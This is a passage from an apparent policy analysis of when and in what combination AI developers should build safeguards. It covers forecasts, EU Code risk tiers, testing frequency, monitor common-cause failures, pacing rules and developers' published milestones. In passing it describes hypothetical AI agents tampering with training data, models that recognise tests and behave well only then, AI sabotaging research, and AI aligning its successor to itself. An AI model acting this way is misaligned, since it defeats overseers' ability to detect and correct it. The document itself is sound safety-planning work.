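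Setting a deadline too early also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues point out that money and staff devoted to a speculative danger are unavailable for present ones, and that premature rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply. People tend to underrate these losses because they are spread out and hard to count. If they ignore these losses, an argument from catastrophe could justify almost any amount of precaution. Engineers may also build the safeguard around a kind of model that the company has stopped using by the time the danger arrives.

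For safety and security, Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. They reason that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is much worse than building the means to test for it too soon. This argument is convincing for tests, records and monitoring, which are fairly cheap and useful in most scenarios. It is less convincing for a policy like Gan's learn-then-replay, under which customers get nothing for 30 months. The value of a is much larger for such a policy, so the formula gives a later percentile.

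### When the forecast moves

A forecast can change several times during a nine-month project. In late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. During 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, while Metaculus's forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later. A developer that had delayed its safeguards after the first change would soon have had to speed them up if it followed the AI Futures Project, or would have delayed them further if it followed Metaculus.

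The two groups forecast slightly different things. The AI Futures Project focuses mostly on AI that automates AI research, while the Metaculus question is about a single system that passes a set list of tests. The definition can move a date by decades. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Before changing a deadline, a developer should therefore check that the new date refers to the capability in its own trigger.

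If a developer revises its milestone dates as capability forecasts change, it makes sense to respond faster when a forecast moves earlier than when it moves later. The developer can review its plans as soon as credible evidence brings the date forward, but postpone work only after the later date has held for, say, two quarterly reviews. It can also start cheap work with long lead times, such as hiring and design, regardless of the forecast, and reschedule only the expensive work when the forecast changes.

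A revised estimate sometimes leaves too little time to finish a safeguard. Suppose the invented company began its nine-month monitoring project in September 2026 to be ready by June 2027, and its estimate then moves to March, three months before the monitoring will be ready. More engineers might help a little, but the company can close the gap by removing the agents' permission to change training data in March and restoring it once the monitoring passes its test. Requiring the monitoring to catch only 80 alterations in 100, instead of 95, would also let the company meet the date, but it would not reduce the danger.

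Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI systems can complete software projects that take several weeks on their own, or when they have substantially automated more than half of AI research. They don't want such events to trigger automatic responses, because people dispute what a threshold means even as AI crosses it. That is a reasonable view for a government choosing among many policies, but a developer with one specific safeguard to build could use the dispute as a reason to delay.

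### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

European rules already call for dates of this kind from developers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice as a way of complying. Under Measure 4.1 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, signatories must define "systemic risk tiers", or levels of danger, for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what models can do, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached.

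Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds "the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by their existing models. The estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions" and can draw on forecasts and surveys produced with other companies. Signatories must justify their estimates and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. They must also describe, in general terms, the safeguards they would need at each tier.

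For the example in this section, an entry could give the three percentiles, state the assumption that horizons double every 131 days, and list METR's findings at Anthropic as a reason the date might be too late. The EU's AI Office would receive the entry unredacted within five business days of the company confirming its framework. Under Measure 3.5, companies should also use their best efforts to collect information for these estimates after a model goes on the market.

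Measure 1.1 doesn't set a deadline, specify which percentile to plan for, or require companies to state when work on the next tier's safeguards will begin. A company could correctly forecast that it will reach a tier in six months, describe a safeguard that takes nine months to build, and still provide the required information. It would then have to hold the model back under the Code's separate rule that signatories go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The AI Office could find such gaps early by asking for the safeguards' lead time alongside each estimate.

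Companies must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework has become inadequate. They must consider how they expect to develop and use their models over the following 12 months. At one doubling every 131 days, the time horizon grows almost sevenfold in a year, so an estimate may be badly out of date before its annual review.

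### How often to test

Even a good date is only an estimate, so a developer has to keep testing, often enough that no model goes from clearly safe to dangerous between two tests. If T is the time between tests and d is the horizon's doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between tests.

| Time between tests | Growth if d = 89 days | Growth if d = 131 days | Growth if d = 207 days |
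|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 17 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

A developer that tests every six months and fears an 89-day doubling time would have to treat any reading above about 40 hours (167 / 4.1) as if it were 167 hours. If it tested every month, it could wait until a reading of about 130 hours. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and doesn't evaluate every new model, so a developer can't rely on the public tracker alone.

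AI progress comes in steps, so a fixed calendar is risky. METR measured a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and more than double that, about 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, and it added the two models to its tracker two months apart. The actual increase is probably larger, because the Opus 4.5 figure predates the March correction.

The Code has companies run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they can define by time, computing power, stage of development or the access a model gets. In METR's November 2025 revision of its example framework, a hypothetical developer tests at each doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), after each phase of later training, and before giving the model new tools or using it for important internal work. The most capable model on the market gets a full assessment at least every six months, with a few exceptions,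 such as when a more capable model is less than a month away.

The Code also requires a safety margin to cover improvements in models after a test and capabilities that testers fail to bring out. A developer can calculate part of this margin from its own schedule. If the safeguard takes nine months to build and tests are six months apart, the developer may have to start building up to 15 months before the capability arrives. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, the developer would have to start when a test first shows a horizon of about 15 hours, not far above Opus 4.6's 12 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the starting point falls to about five hours, and METR's measurements put the best models at or near that level by the end of 2025.

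## Which interventions matter most in combination

A developer that knows when to start building safeguards still has to choose which to build first, because it rarely has the staff to start them all at once. The effect of one safeguard usually depends on which others are in place, so ranking them by how much each would lower the risk on its own usually gives the wrong priorities.

Suppose the invented company estimates a 20 percent chance that tampering gets into a released model this year, and is considering two interventions, A and B. The table shows three ways they could combine, with made-up figures.

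| How A and B combine | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects multiply | 20% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| They are substitutes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| They are complements | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

Effects multiply when interventions block separate steps. If intervention A halves the chance that an agent tries to tamper and intervention B halves the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed, the two together leave a quarter of the risk. But if the risk starts at 20%, B removes ten percentage points on its own and only five once A is in place.

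Interventions that prevent the same failures are substitutes, so two monitoring systems that catch the same half of the alterations are no better than one. Complements depend on each other to be effective. An alarm, for example, doesn't lower the risk if nobody has the authority to stop training, and an employee with that authority can't use it well without an alarm. Ranking interventions one at a time would put both the alarm and the authority at the bottom of the list, although together they cut the risk to 5 percent.

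### Safeguards that fail for the same reason

Developers often respond to an imperfect safeguard by adding another one behind it. If two monitoring systems each miss 10 percent of alterations and their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. But suppose half of each system's misses come from a gap in the log that both systems read. Then 5 percent of alterations get past both systems because of the gap, and a few more get past both by chance:

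0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 5.3 percent.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The invented company's milestone requires its monitoring to flag 95 of 100 planted alterations. If the two systems' misses were independent, the pair should catch 99. With the gap in the log, the pair catches about 94.7 on average, just short of the requirement. Adding a third system that reads the same log would lower the share of alterations missed only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent, while closing half the gap would lower it to 2.8 percent.

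To measure how much the failures overlap, the company has to count the alterations that both systems miss, because multiplying their separate miss rates assumes the failures are independent. Out of 1,000 planted alterations, about 10 would get past both systems if the failures were independent, and about 53 would if they shared the common cause. The test will still mislead if the team plants alterations only on machines that appear in the log, because it then leaves out the machines the log is missing.

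Different alignment methods can also fail for the same reason. Training a model on people's ratings and having people review its work both fail when people can't tell good work from bad. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass several different tests, so another test of its behaviour would add little. Another kind of evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings, might add more.

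A skilled attacker can be the common cause of several safeguards failing. If one attacker in ten can beat every safeguard and the other nine can't beat any, each safeguard fails 10 percent of the time, and so does any combination of them. Attacks can also get through gaps between safeguards. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) divides the protection of a biology assistant into curating the training data, training the model to behave safely, enforcing rules while people use it, and testing it with attacks. It cites evidence from benchmarks and real use that jailbreaks get through when developers deploy such defences in isolation.

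### Two measures against a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) contains expert estimates for at least one combination of interventions. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under 13 scenarios for what AI can do.

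The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus, the median was 1.25 percent.

The institute then asked the experts to assume two measures were in place. AI companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require sellers of synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders. With both measures, the median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. By these estimates, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of annual risk, and the measures remove 0.85 points, or 89 percent of the added risk. All of the estimates are judgments about an event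 with very little history.

The institute's summary gives only the joint effect of the two measures, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Three very different patterns fit that joint effect. In the table, only the starting level of 1.25 percent and the 0.4 percent for both measures come from the survey.

| Possible pattern | Model safeguards alone | DNA screening alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
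| Equal effects that multiply | 0.61% | 0.61% | 0.4% |
| Safeguards do all the work | 0.4% | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Each is useless without the other | 1.25% | 1.25% | 0.4% |

Forecasts for each measure alone would allow a simple test of whether the measures overlap. Suppose each measure alone lowered the risk to 0.5 percent, leaving 21 percent of the risk that AI adds. If their effects multiplied, the two together would leave about 4 percent of that added risk, for a total risk of 0.34 percent. A joint forecast of 0.4 percent would then mean that the measures partly overlap. The test would be imprecise, because with rounding, the share of added risk left under the joint forecast could be anywhere from about 5 to 16 percent.

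Model safeguards limit advice while screening limits materials, and different organisations run them, so they should share fewer causes of failure than two filters on the same model. But a person skilled enough to get past one may be better than average at getting past the other, and a model whose safeguards have failed might help its user evade screening. Jailbreak protection and weight security also complement each other, because jailbreak protection does little once anyone can download the weights and remove the model's refusals.

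To keep the risk at 0.4 percent without any screening, a developer's safeguards would have to remove 89 percent of the risk that AI adds. If a screening law removed half of that risk (an invented figure) and the two effects combined multiplicatively, 79 percent would be enough. A developer that assumes the law will pass should say so in its milestone and state the higher requirement that applies if it doesn't.

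The experts predicted dates that were much too late. Most expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants didn't expect AI to match top virologists until after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched top virologists by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another capability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. A planner who relied on this survey for both risks and dates would have scheduled the two measures for around 2030, even though the condition the experts linked to a fivefold increase in risk had already been met.

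A test score doesn't show that half of non-experts can make a virus, so the 1.25 percent scenario may not happen soon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial with novices.

### Six ways to pace a developer

For loss of control to AI, Gan's model of a single lab can be used to compare six rules that a government might impose. All six affect how the lab uses its compute, and most come from the AI Futures Project's proposals. The table uses the settings of Gan's main scenario, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

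| Rule | What the lab does | What an auditor has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause without safety research | Gives all its compute to customers for 12 months | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | Stops capability research for 12 months and moves its compute to safety | That the freed compute really does safety research |
| Compute floors | Reserves 25% of compute for safety and about 67% for customers | How the lab classifies its compute |
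| Safety floor | Moves compute from customers to safety and leaves capability research alone | How the lab classifies its compute |
| Lagged research models | Uses only models from 21 months earlier for capability research | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | Slows down when the hazard reaches the ceiling and moves the freed compute to safety | The hazard itself |

Gan adjusts each rule to delay development by up to 12 months, except the safety floor, which causes no delay. He then repeats the comparison under different assumptions about safety research, resetting the rules each time. The next table gives the remaining chance of catastrophe under three of those assumptions. These figures are projections, and the risk isn't known as precisely as their decimals might suggest.

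| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16.4% | 59.7% | 11.8% |
| Pause with safety research | 20.2% | 54.2% | 19.7% |
| Safety floor | 45.9% | 67.6% | 39.1% |
| Pause without safety research | 62.7% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| Risk ceiling | 64.5% | 99.5% | 10.0% |
| Lagged research models | 68.2% | 87.1% | 56.1% |

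In the main scenario, the two best rules combine a delay with much more safety research from early on. The safety floor, which adds safety research without delay, leaves a risk of 45.9 percent, and the pause without safety research leaves 62.7 percent. If the effects of those two rules on cumulative hazard multiplied, the risk would be about 35 percent. The compute floors, which both slow the lab and raise its safety research, leave less than half that risk. This comparison is rough because the settings differ and the pause also removes the 5 percent of compute that the lab usually uses for safety.

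Time and safety effort are complements in this model because the knowledge gained is the speed of learning multiplied by the number of months, and each addition to knowledge shrinks all later hazard by the same proportion. If all compute goes to customers during a 12-month pause at the start, the lab still learns a little from its existing models, and 60 percent of the later hazard remains. If safety gets its usual 5 percent of compute, 36 percent remains. If the lab also moves its capability-research compute to safety, 11 percent remains.

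Moving the customers' compute as well would reduce this to 6 percent, a small gain for cutting customers off entirely. The part of learning that depends on compute grows only with the square root of the safety share, so the first 50 extra percentage points raise learning to 2.16 times its original speed, and the remaining 45 raise it only to 2.74 times. Extra time has no diminishing returns in the model, so the lab could gain the same knowledge by pausing for about 15 months instead of 12 and leave customers their full share.

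A delay can even do harm if safety research produces nothing. The lab then spends longer with every dangerous model and has no better protection when it builds the next one. In that case the compute floors raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points and the lagged models by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the very start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later moves through the dangerous levels faster. Pauses that begin after month 12.8 raise the risk. Gan warns that this benefit of an early pause assumes the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If rushing makes advances more dangerous, the stored-up compute could make a pause harmful.

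The best time to pause also depends on how productive safety research is at each stage and how long its results stay useful. If safety research is equally productive throughout, the lab should pause at once and move its research compute to safety. When the lab then follows its original path a year late, a 15 percent risk remains. If better models instead make safety research three times as productive, but half of what the lab learns early becomes useless later, the best time to pause is month 9.2. This leaves a 27 percent risk, only slightly below the 30 percent from pausing at once.

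The risk ceiling's rank varies more across scenarios than any other rule's. It ranks fifth in the main scenario, last when safety research is weak, and first when safety research improves with the models. In the main scenario, the hazard doesn't reach the ceiling until month 13.1, so the lab does only its usual amount of safety research for more than a year, then delays at levels where merely operating a model is dangerous. This late delay is far more useful if late research is much more productive.

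A government that adopts a ceiling commits to a limit on the hazard but leaves the length of the delay uncertain, whereas compute floors and pauses fix the dates and leave the risk uncertain. Gan's ceiling causes a one-year delay at the fitted productivity of safety research. The delay would be 25 months if that research were half as productive, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

### Why the AI Futures Project prefers another order

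The AI Futures Project lists its options in the order a government could introduce them. It would begin with a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which needs almost no preparation. It would then choose either compute floors or a limit on the models used for AI research, such as a nine-month lag, and work towards a risk ceiling enforced by outside assessors. It considers the ceiling the best option if a government can run it well, but the ceiling ranks near the bottom in Gan's main scenario.

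Much of this disagreement is about when extra time is most valuable. The AI Futures Project thinks time is much more valuable late in the process, when the danger is higher and more capable AI systems can help with alignment. Compute floors gain most of their time earlier. Gan's main scenario assumes safety research is equally productive throughout, but the ceiling ranks first when he assumes that research becomes more productive as models improve. Evidence on whether stronger models make safety research more productive would therefore help settle the choice more than further argument about the rules.

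Gan's model also gives the lab only two ways to respond to a ceiling, slowing down and moving compute to safety. The AI Futures Project expects real companies to take other measures, such as choosing safer but less efficient designs, monitoring their agents more closely, or withdrawing an AI that tries to align its successor to itself. If these measures work, a ceiling lowers risk with less slowdown and less compute moved to safety than in Gan's model.

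A similar defence applies to the lagged-models rule. The AI Futures Project favours it partly because it delays the point at which the AI systems doing research could sabotage that research. Gan's hazard formula doesn't account for which model does the research, so the rule's low score leaves out one of the main reasons for adopting it.

Some of the proposals can be enforced only in combination with others. One is a minimum share of compute for safety research. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, so a company could appear to meet the minimum while using the compute to make its models more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish the code and results from this compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used it for capability research would then pay for the research and share the benefits with its competitors.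 The project suggests starting the minimum at around 5 percent of compute, adjusting the publication rules until the work produces safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raising the minimum to about 25 percent.

It also recommends combining that minimum with a minimum for customers. Either could slow development if the government set it high enough, but together they let the company keep earning income while safety research continues. It advises against combining compute floors with lagged models, although it would allow the lag alongside a safety minimum.

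Security against theft makes all these rules more valuable. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the US slowed down while rapidly improving its security, its lead over China might even grow, because Chinese companies could steal less from American ones. A larger lead would leave more time for safety research.

### What 76 experts would combine

A government can't run most interventions through a model like Gan's, so it may ask experts instead. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. About 40 percent worked in academia and 40 percent for non-profits, but only 8 percent in industry. The specialists rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk, and each chose a preferred combination of up to ten measures.

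Eight measures stood out. The middle column shows the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that a measure would be effective. The last column is a judgment about what else each measure needs and doesn't come from the survey.

| Measure | Experts who agreed | What it needs in order to lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Recipients who change what they do |
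| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% | Authority to delay the release |
| Outside audit before release | 62–87% | Access to the model, and authority to delay |
| Outside review of the developer's tests | 63–83% | A duty to repeat weak tests |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% | Someone who investigates their reports |
| Risk committees and similar internal structures | 59–79% | Reliable information about the models |
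| Risk limits that trigger a halt | 51–78% | Tests that show when a model reaches a limit |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% | Weights that nobody has stolen |

The top three measures in the table each appeared in more than 40 percent of the preferred combinations. They mostly produce information, which lowers risk only if somebody acts on it. An audit that finds a dangerous model changes nothing if the company is still allowed to release it. Yet limits that trigger a halt received less support than audits did.

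This is probably partly because the experts rated each measure on the assumption that the law would require it, companies would carry it out well, and competent regulators would oversee it. An audit needs a competent regulator to be useful, so the experts were rating the two in combination. A government without such a regulator shouldn't expect the same benefit from audits, and may do better to set up the regulator first.

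The percentages also show how many experts think a measure would help, not how much it would help. If 90 percent of experts think one measure would help slightly and 50 percent think another would prevent most disasters, the less popular measure could easily be the better one. The combinations experts chose are only weak evidence of which measures work well together, because an expert may choose two measures that both seem good without thinking they strengthen each other. There are also 8.4 million ways to choose ten measures from 27, so 76 people can cover hardly any of them. At least 91 percent of the experts considered every measure technically feasible, so feasibility doesn't narrow the list much.

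### Running each intervention alone and together

Ecologists have also had to work out which interventions matter most in combination. In *Bending the Curve of Terrestrial Biodiversity Needs an Integrated Strategy*, Leclère, Obersteiner and colleagues (2020) linked several models of land use to several models of biodiversity. They divided interventions into conservation, changes in farming and trade, and changes in what people eat and waste, then ran the models with each group alone and with all three together. On average across the models, ambitious conservation alone avoided a little over half of the projected losses, while all three groups together avoided more than two thirds. Using several models also showed which results depended on one team's assumptions. AI planners can copy this design, but they don't have decades of records to check their models against, as ecologists do.

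For two interventions, the design needs four estimates: with neither, with each alone, and with both. For three, it needs eight. That is few enough for a survey like the Forecasting Research Institute's, provided that the same experts answer every question and the researchers calculate the interaction separately for each expert. Calculating it from the median answers can mislead, because the medians for different questions may come from different experts.

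When two interventions are complements, a planner should give them a single milestone, since finishing one early achieves little. The invented company could test its alarm and its authority to stop training with 20 unannounced drills. In each, the security team plants an alteration and times how long someone takes to halt the training run. The milestone might require a halt within an hour in at least 19 drills. If the alarm works every time but the manager on duty waits for permission from the head of research, the company misses the milestone.

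## What happened to the milestones developers published

Few of the goals that developers have published are as exact as that drill. OpenAI set one of the earliest, and probably the most ambitious, in a July 2023 post, *Introducing Superalignment*. The company aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the effort 20 percent of the compute it had already secured, and assigned the work to a new team led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

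OpenAI set a deadline of July 2027 for the goal and an unusually demanding standard for success. It would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced the wider community of machine learning and safety researchers. But it didn't specify a test for whether the problem was solved, a result due before the four years were up, or anything it would stop doing if the research failed.

The promise of compute was easier to measure, but it was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it would have later. If the company's compute had doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for his lab, the promised amount would have been 1.25 percent of the total after two years (20 / 2⁴) and less than 0.1 percent after four.

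OpenAI apparently never provided even that much computing power. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Outsiders learned of the apparent shortfall only because people familiar with the team then told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to the promised 20 percent.

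### Anthropic's roadmap from February to November 2026

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is much easier to follow because the company logs every change and archives the old wording of each goal. The roadmap began with eight goals in February 2026, and Anthropic has added four since. The table shows the status of the goals in late November.

| Goal | First due date | Measure | Outcome | Who judged it, and what outsiders can see |
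|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ambitious security research | 1 April 2026 | One to three projects under way, with further goals and dates | Declared met on 2 April, with two projects | Anthropic; a short notice |
| Review data retention | 1 April 2026 | An internal report, then a new goal or a notice that there won't be one | Report finished on 29 March; no new goal | Anthropic; the report is internal |
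| Plan a high-security research environment, phase 1 (added in April) | 15 May 2026 | An inventory of components and a first analysis of costs and timelines | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" | Anthropic; a summary |
| Trace outputs to a specific set of weights (added in April) | 30 September 2026 | A prototype | Declared met | Anthropic; a summary |
| Publish a policy roadmap | 1 July 2026 | A set of ambitious proposals | Declared met on 8 July | Anthropic; the text is public |
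| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Checks on training data and systematic alignment assessments | Retired on 19 October | Anthropic; some findings are public |
| Outdo the bug bounty at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Findings at least as substantial in aggregate | Met on 6 October | Anthropic; a summary |
| Automate attack investigations | 1 January 2027 | Effective investigations with little or no human involvement | Open | Not yet judged |
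| Keep central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | "Comprehensive" records, analysed by AI | Open | Not yet judged |
| Harden internal systems | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of improvements | Open; two areas added in October | Not yet judged |
| Propose rules for embedded evaluators (added in October) | 15 December 2026 | A published proposal | Open | Not yet judged |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI (added in October) | 15 January 2027 | A published proposal, or an explanation of why there isn't one | Open | Not yet judged |

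Anthropic has closed seven of the twelve goals and judged that it met six of them. Most of those six only required the company to start, write or build something, such as a report on data retention, so meeting them doesn't show that anyone is safer.

The jailbreak goal is the exception, because it compared the company's performance with that of outsiders. In the 24 comparisons Anthropic relied on, its automated system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished almost three months early. It plans to publish a fuller account, which should help outsiders judge how strong the human submissions were.

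In May, ten days before phase 1 of the high-security environment was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that the same people could work on general hardening. This was reasonable, and the company announced it before the deadline. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon, so the research seems to have changed its view. However, it had done little on physical security, which the project was also supposed to simulate. Anthropic concluded that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", a conclusion it could not have reached if the goal had been more precise.

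The data-retention goal required Anthropic to follow up within six weeks of finishing the report, either by publishing a new goal or by announcing that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it wouldn't, explaining that it had begun a major project on data retention and that a dated goal wouldn't help. The goal on the pace of AI has a similar opt-out. Such opt-outs fairly reflect uncertainty about what the research will find, but outsiders can count on nothing more than an explanation.

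The largest remaining goal, hardening internal systems, is due on 1 July 2027. That could be several months too late if AI automates research "as soon as early 2027". The roadmap allows for this, since Anthropic expects by then only "to have accomplished most of the goals listed above".

### An alignment goal without a successor

Anthropic's only dated goal for alignment was to uphold Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how its models are supposed to behave. The company committed to keeping the public version up to date, checking a representative sample of its training data against it, and assessing each model's behaviour. It would also "thoroughly red-team" its own arguments that the models are safe, probably by testing its methods on models built to be misaligned. The goal was due on 1 October 2026, and Anthropic retired it on 19 October.

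By then, Anthropic had done much of what it set out to do. Its public Constitution was up to date, and its assessments used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. But it had red-teamed its arguments less extensively than it intended, and it had stopped its routine checks of the training data because they found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching.

When a check finds nothing new, the data may be clean or the check may be weak. Planting faulty examples in the sample would show which is true, as the invented company does with its alterations. Anthropic had expressed high confidence in the parts of the assessments that didn't involve interpretability and only moderate confidence in the parts that did, but it delivered the interpretability work and fell short on red-teaming.

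In July, Anthropic had also changed the deadline for updating the public Constitution and called the change a clarification. The 90-day period originally began with an internal revision, but it now begins when a model trained on the revised text is first used. If staff revised the Constitution in January and began using the new model in May, the deadline would move from April to August.

On a strict reading, Anthropic missed part of this goal. It promises in its policy to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out. Here it gives a different reason, that it is reconsidering which goals are most effective for alignment. This may be true, since Bowman's checklist also had no measure for solving alignment. But of the roadmap's four areas (security, safeguards, alignment and policy), alignment is now the only one without a dated goal. The roadmap still lists "measures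 for upholding Claude's Constitution" among the things Anthropic expects to do consistently once AI can automate research.

### Who grades the goals

Anthropic graded all seven closed goals itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures. The company's Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, get closer scrutiny. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of the February report and found that a survey Anthropic had cited about the use of its models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions. A company grading its own goals is likely to miss this sort of criticism.

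Outside evaluators may soon be able to grade the goals too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. Each firm expects to spend at least $1 billion on this over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists checking that a company keeps its safety commitments as one task such evaluators can do. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving similar access in October, and METR will publish its risk assessments.

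The obvious weakness is funding. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. No standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. The policy proposal due on 15 December is supposed to address funding, access and independence. Anthropic did not appear to have published it by 4 December, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation in an essay on 30 November. Anthropic could count that essay as the proposal, but this would be a generous reading of the goal, in which it promised details.

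### From commitments to public goals

The rewrite that created the roadmap also removed Anthropic's general pledge to pause. Whether this was a loss depends partly on how well the older commitments had worked. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The delay hardly mattered, but the company responded by extending the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it switched on its stronger protections, it also narrowed the accompanying security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, who it argued weren't an important part of the danger at that level of capability. In both cases the company openly changed a commitment that had become inconvenient.

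On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The rewrite didn't solve this problem. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one, and readers couldn't tell whether this meant AI progress or researchers' productivity. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), issued in July, the threshold is crossed if models could fully replace the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. If training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, double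 the rate means 81 times (9²), not 18. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which shows how much can depend on such wording. The estimate is right at the new threshold, and METR's range extends well above and below it. Since METR used a benchmark index and the policy refers to the models' capabilities as a whole, an honest assessor could conclude either that the threshold had been reached or that it had not.

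Critics care more about trust than wording. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that withdrawing a promise does harm even if the promise was a mistake. In a second post on the policy, Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and advises readers to plan accordingly. Besides pointing to less careful competitors, Anthropic argues that public goals will push its departments to cooperate, as the old policy did with its stronger protections. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic thinks falling short of the goals would "reflect poorly" on the company.

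The record so far partly supports both sides. The roadmap produced at least one demanding result ahead of schedule. But it hasn't yet required Anthropic to give up much, and the old pledge mattered most when keeping it would have meant a large sacrifice. What remains of that pledge applies mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead, or when all its leading competitors can show that they have the risk under control. An April 2026 addition clarifies that the company may also pause in other circumstances. The current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but no outsider could show that it had failed to consider it.

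### OpenAI's dates for capability

OpenAI has continued to set target dates, but for its models' capabilities. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two internal goals: an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail to meet them.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its "intern" milestone. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The result was less clear-cut than the announcement, so capability goals can evidently be as hard to grade as safety goals. OpenAI relied on its own measurements, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

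The same month, OpenAI called for developers to produce safety cases before frontier training continues. This trigger-based condition is in principle stronger than a date, because training can't continue until someone accepts the safety case. In practice, its strength depends on what level of risk the safety case has to rule out and who accepts it. If the developer decides both, it can always judge its own safety case good enough.

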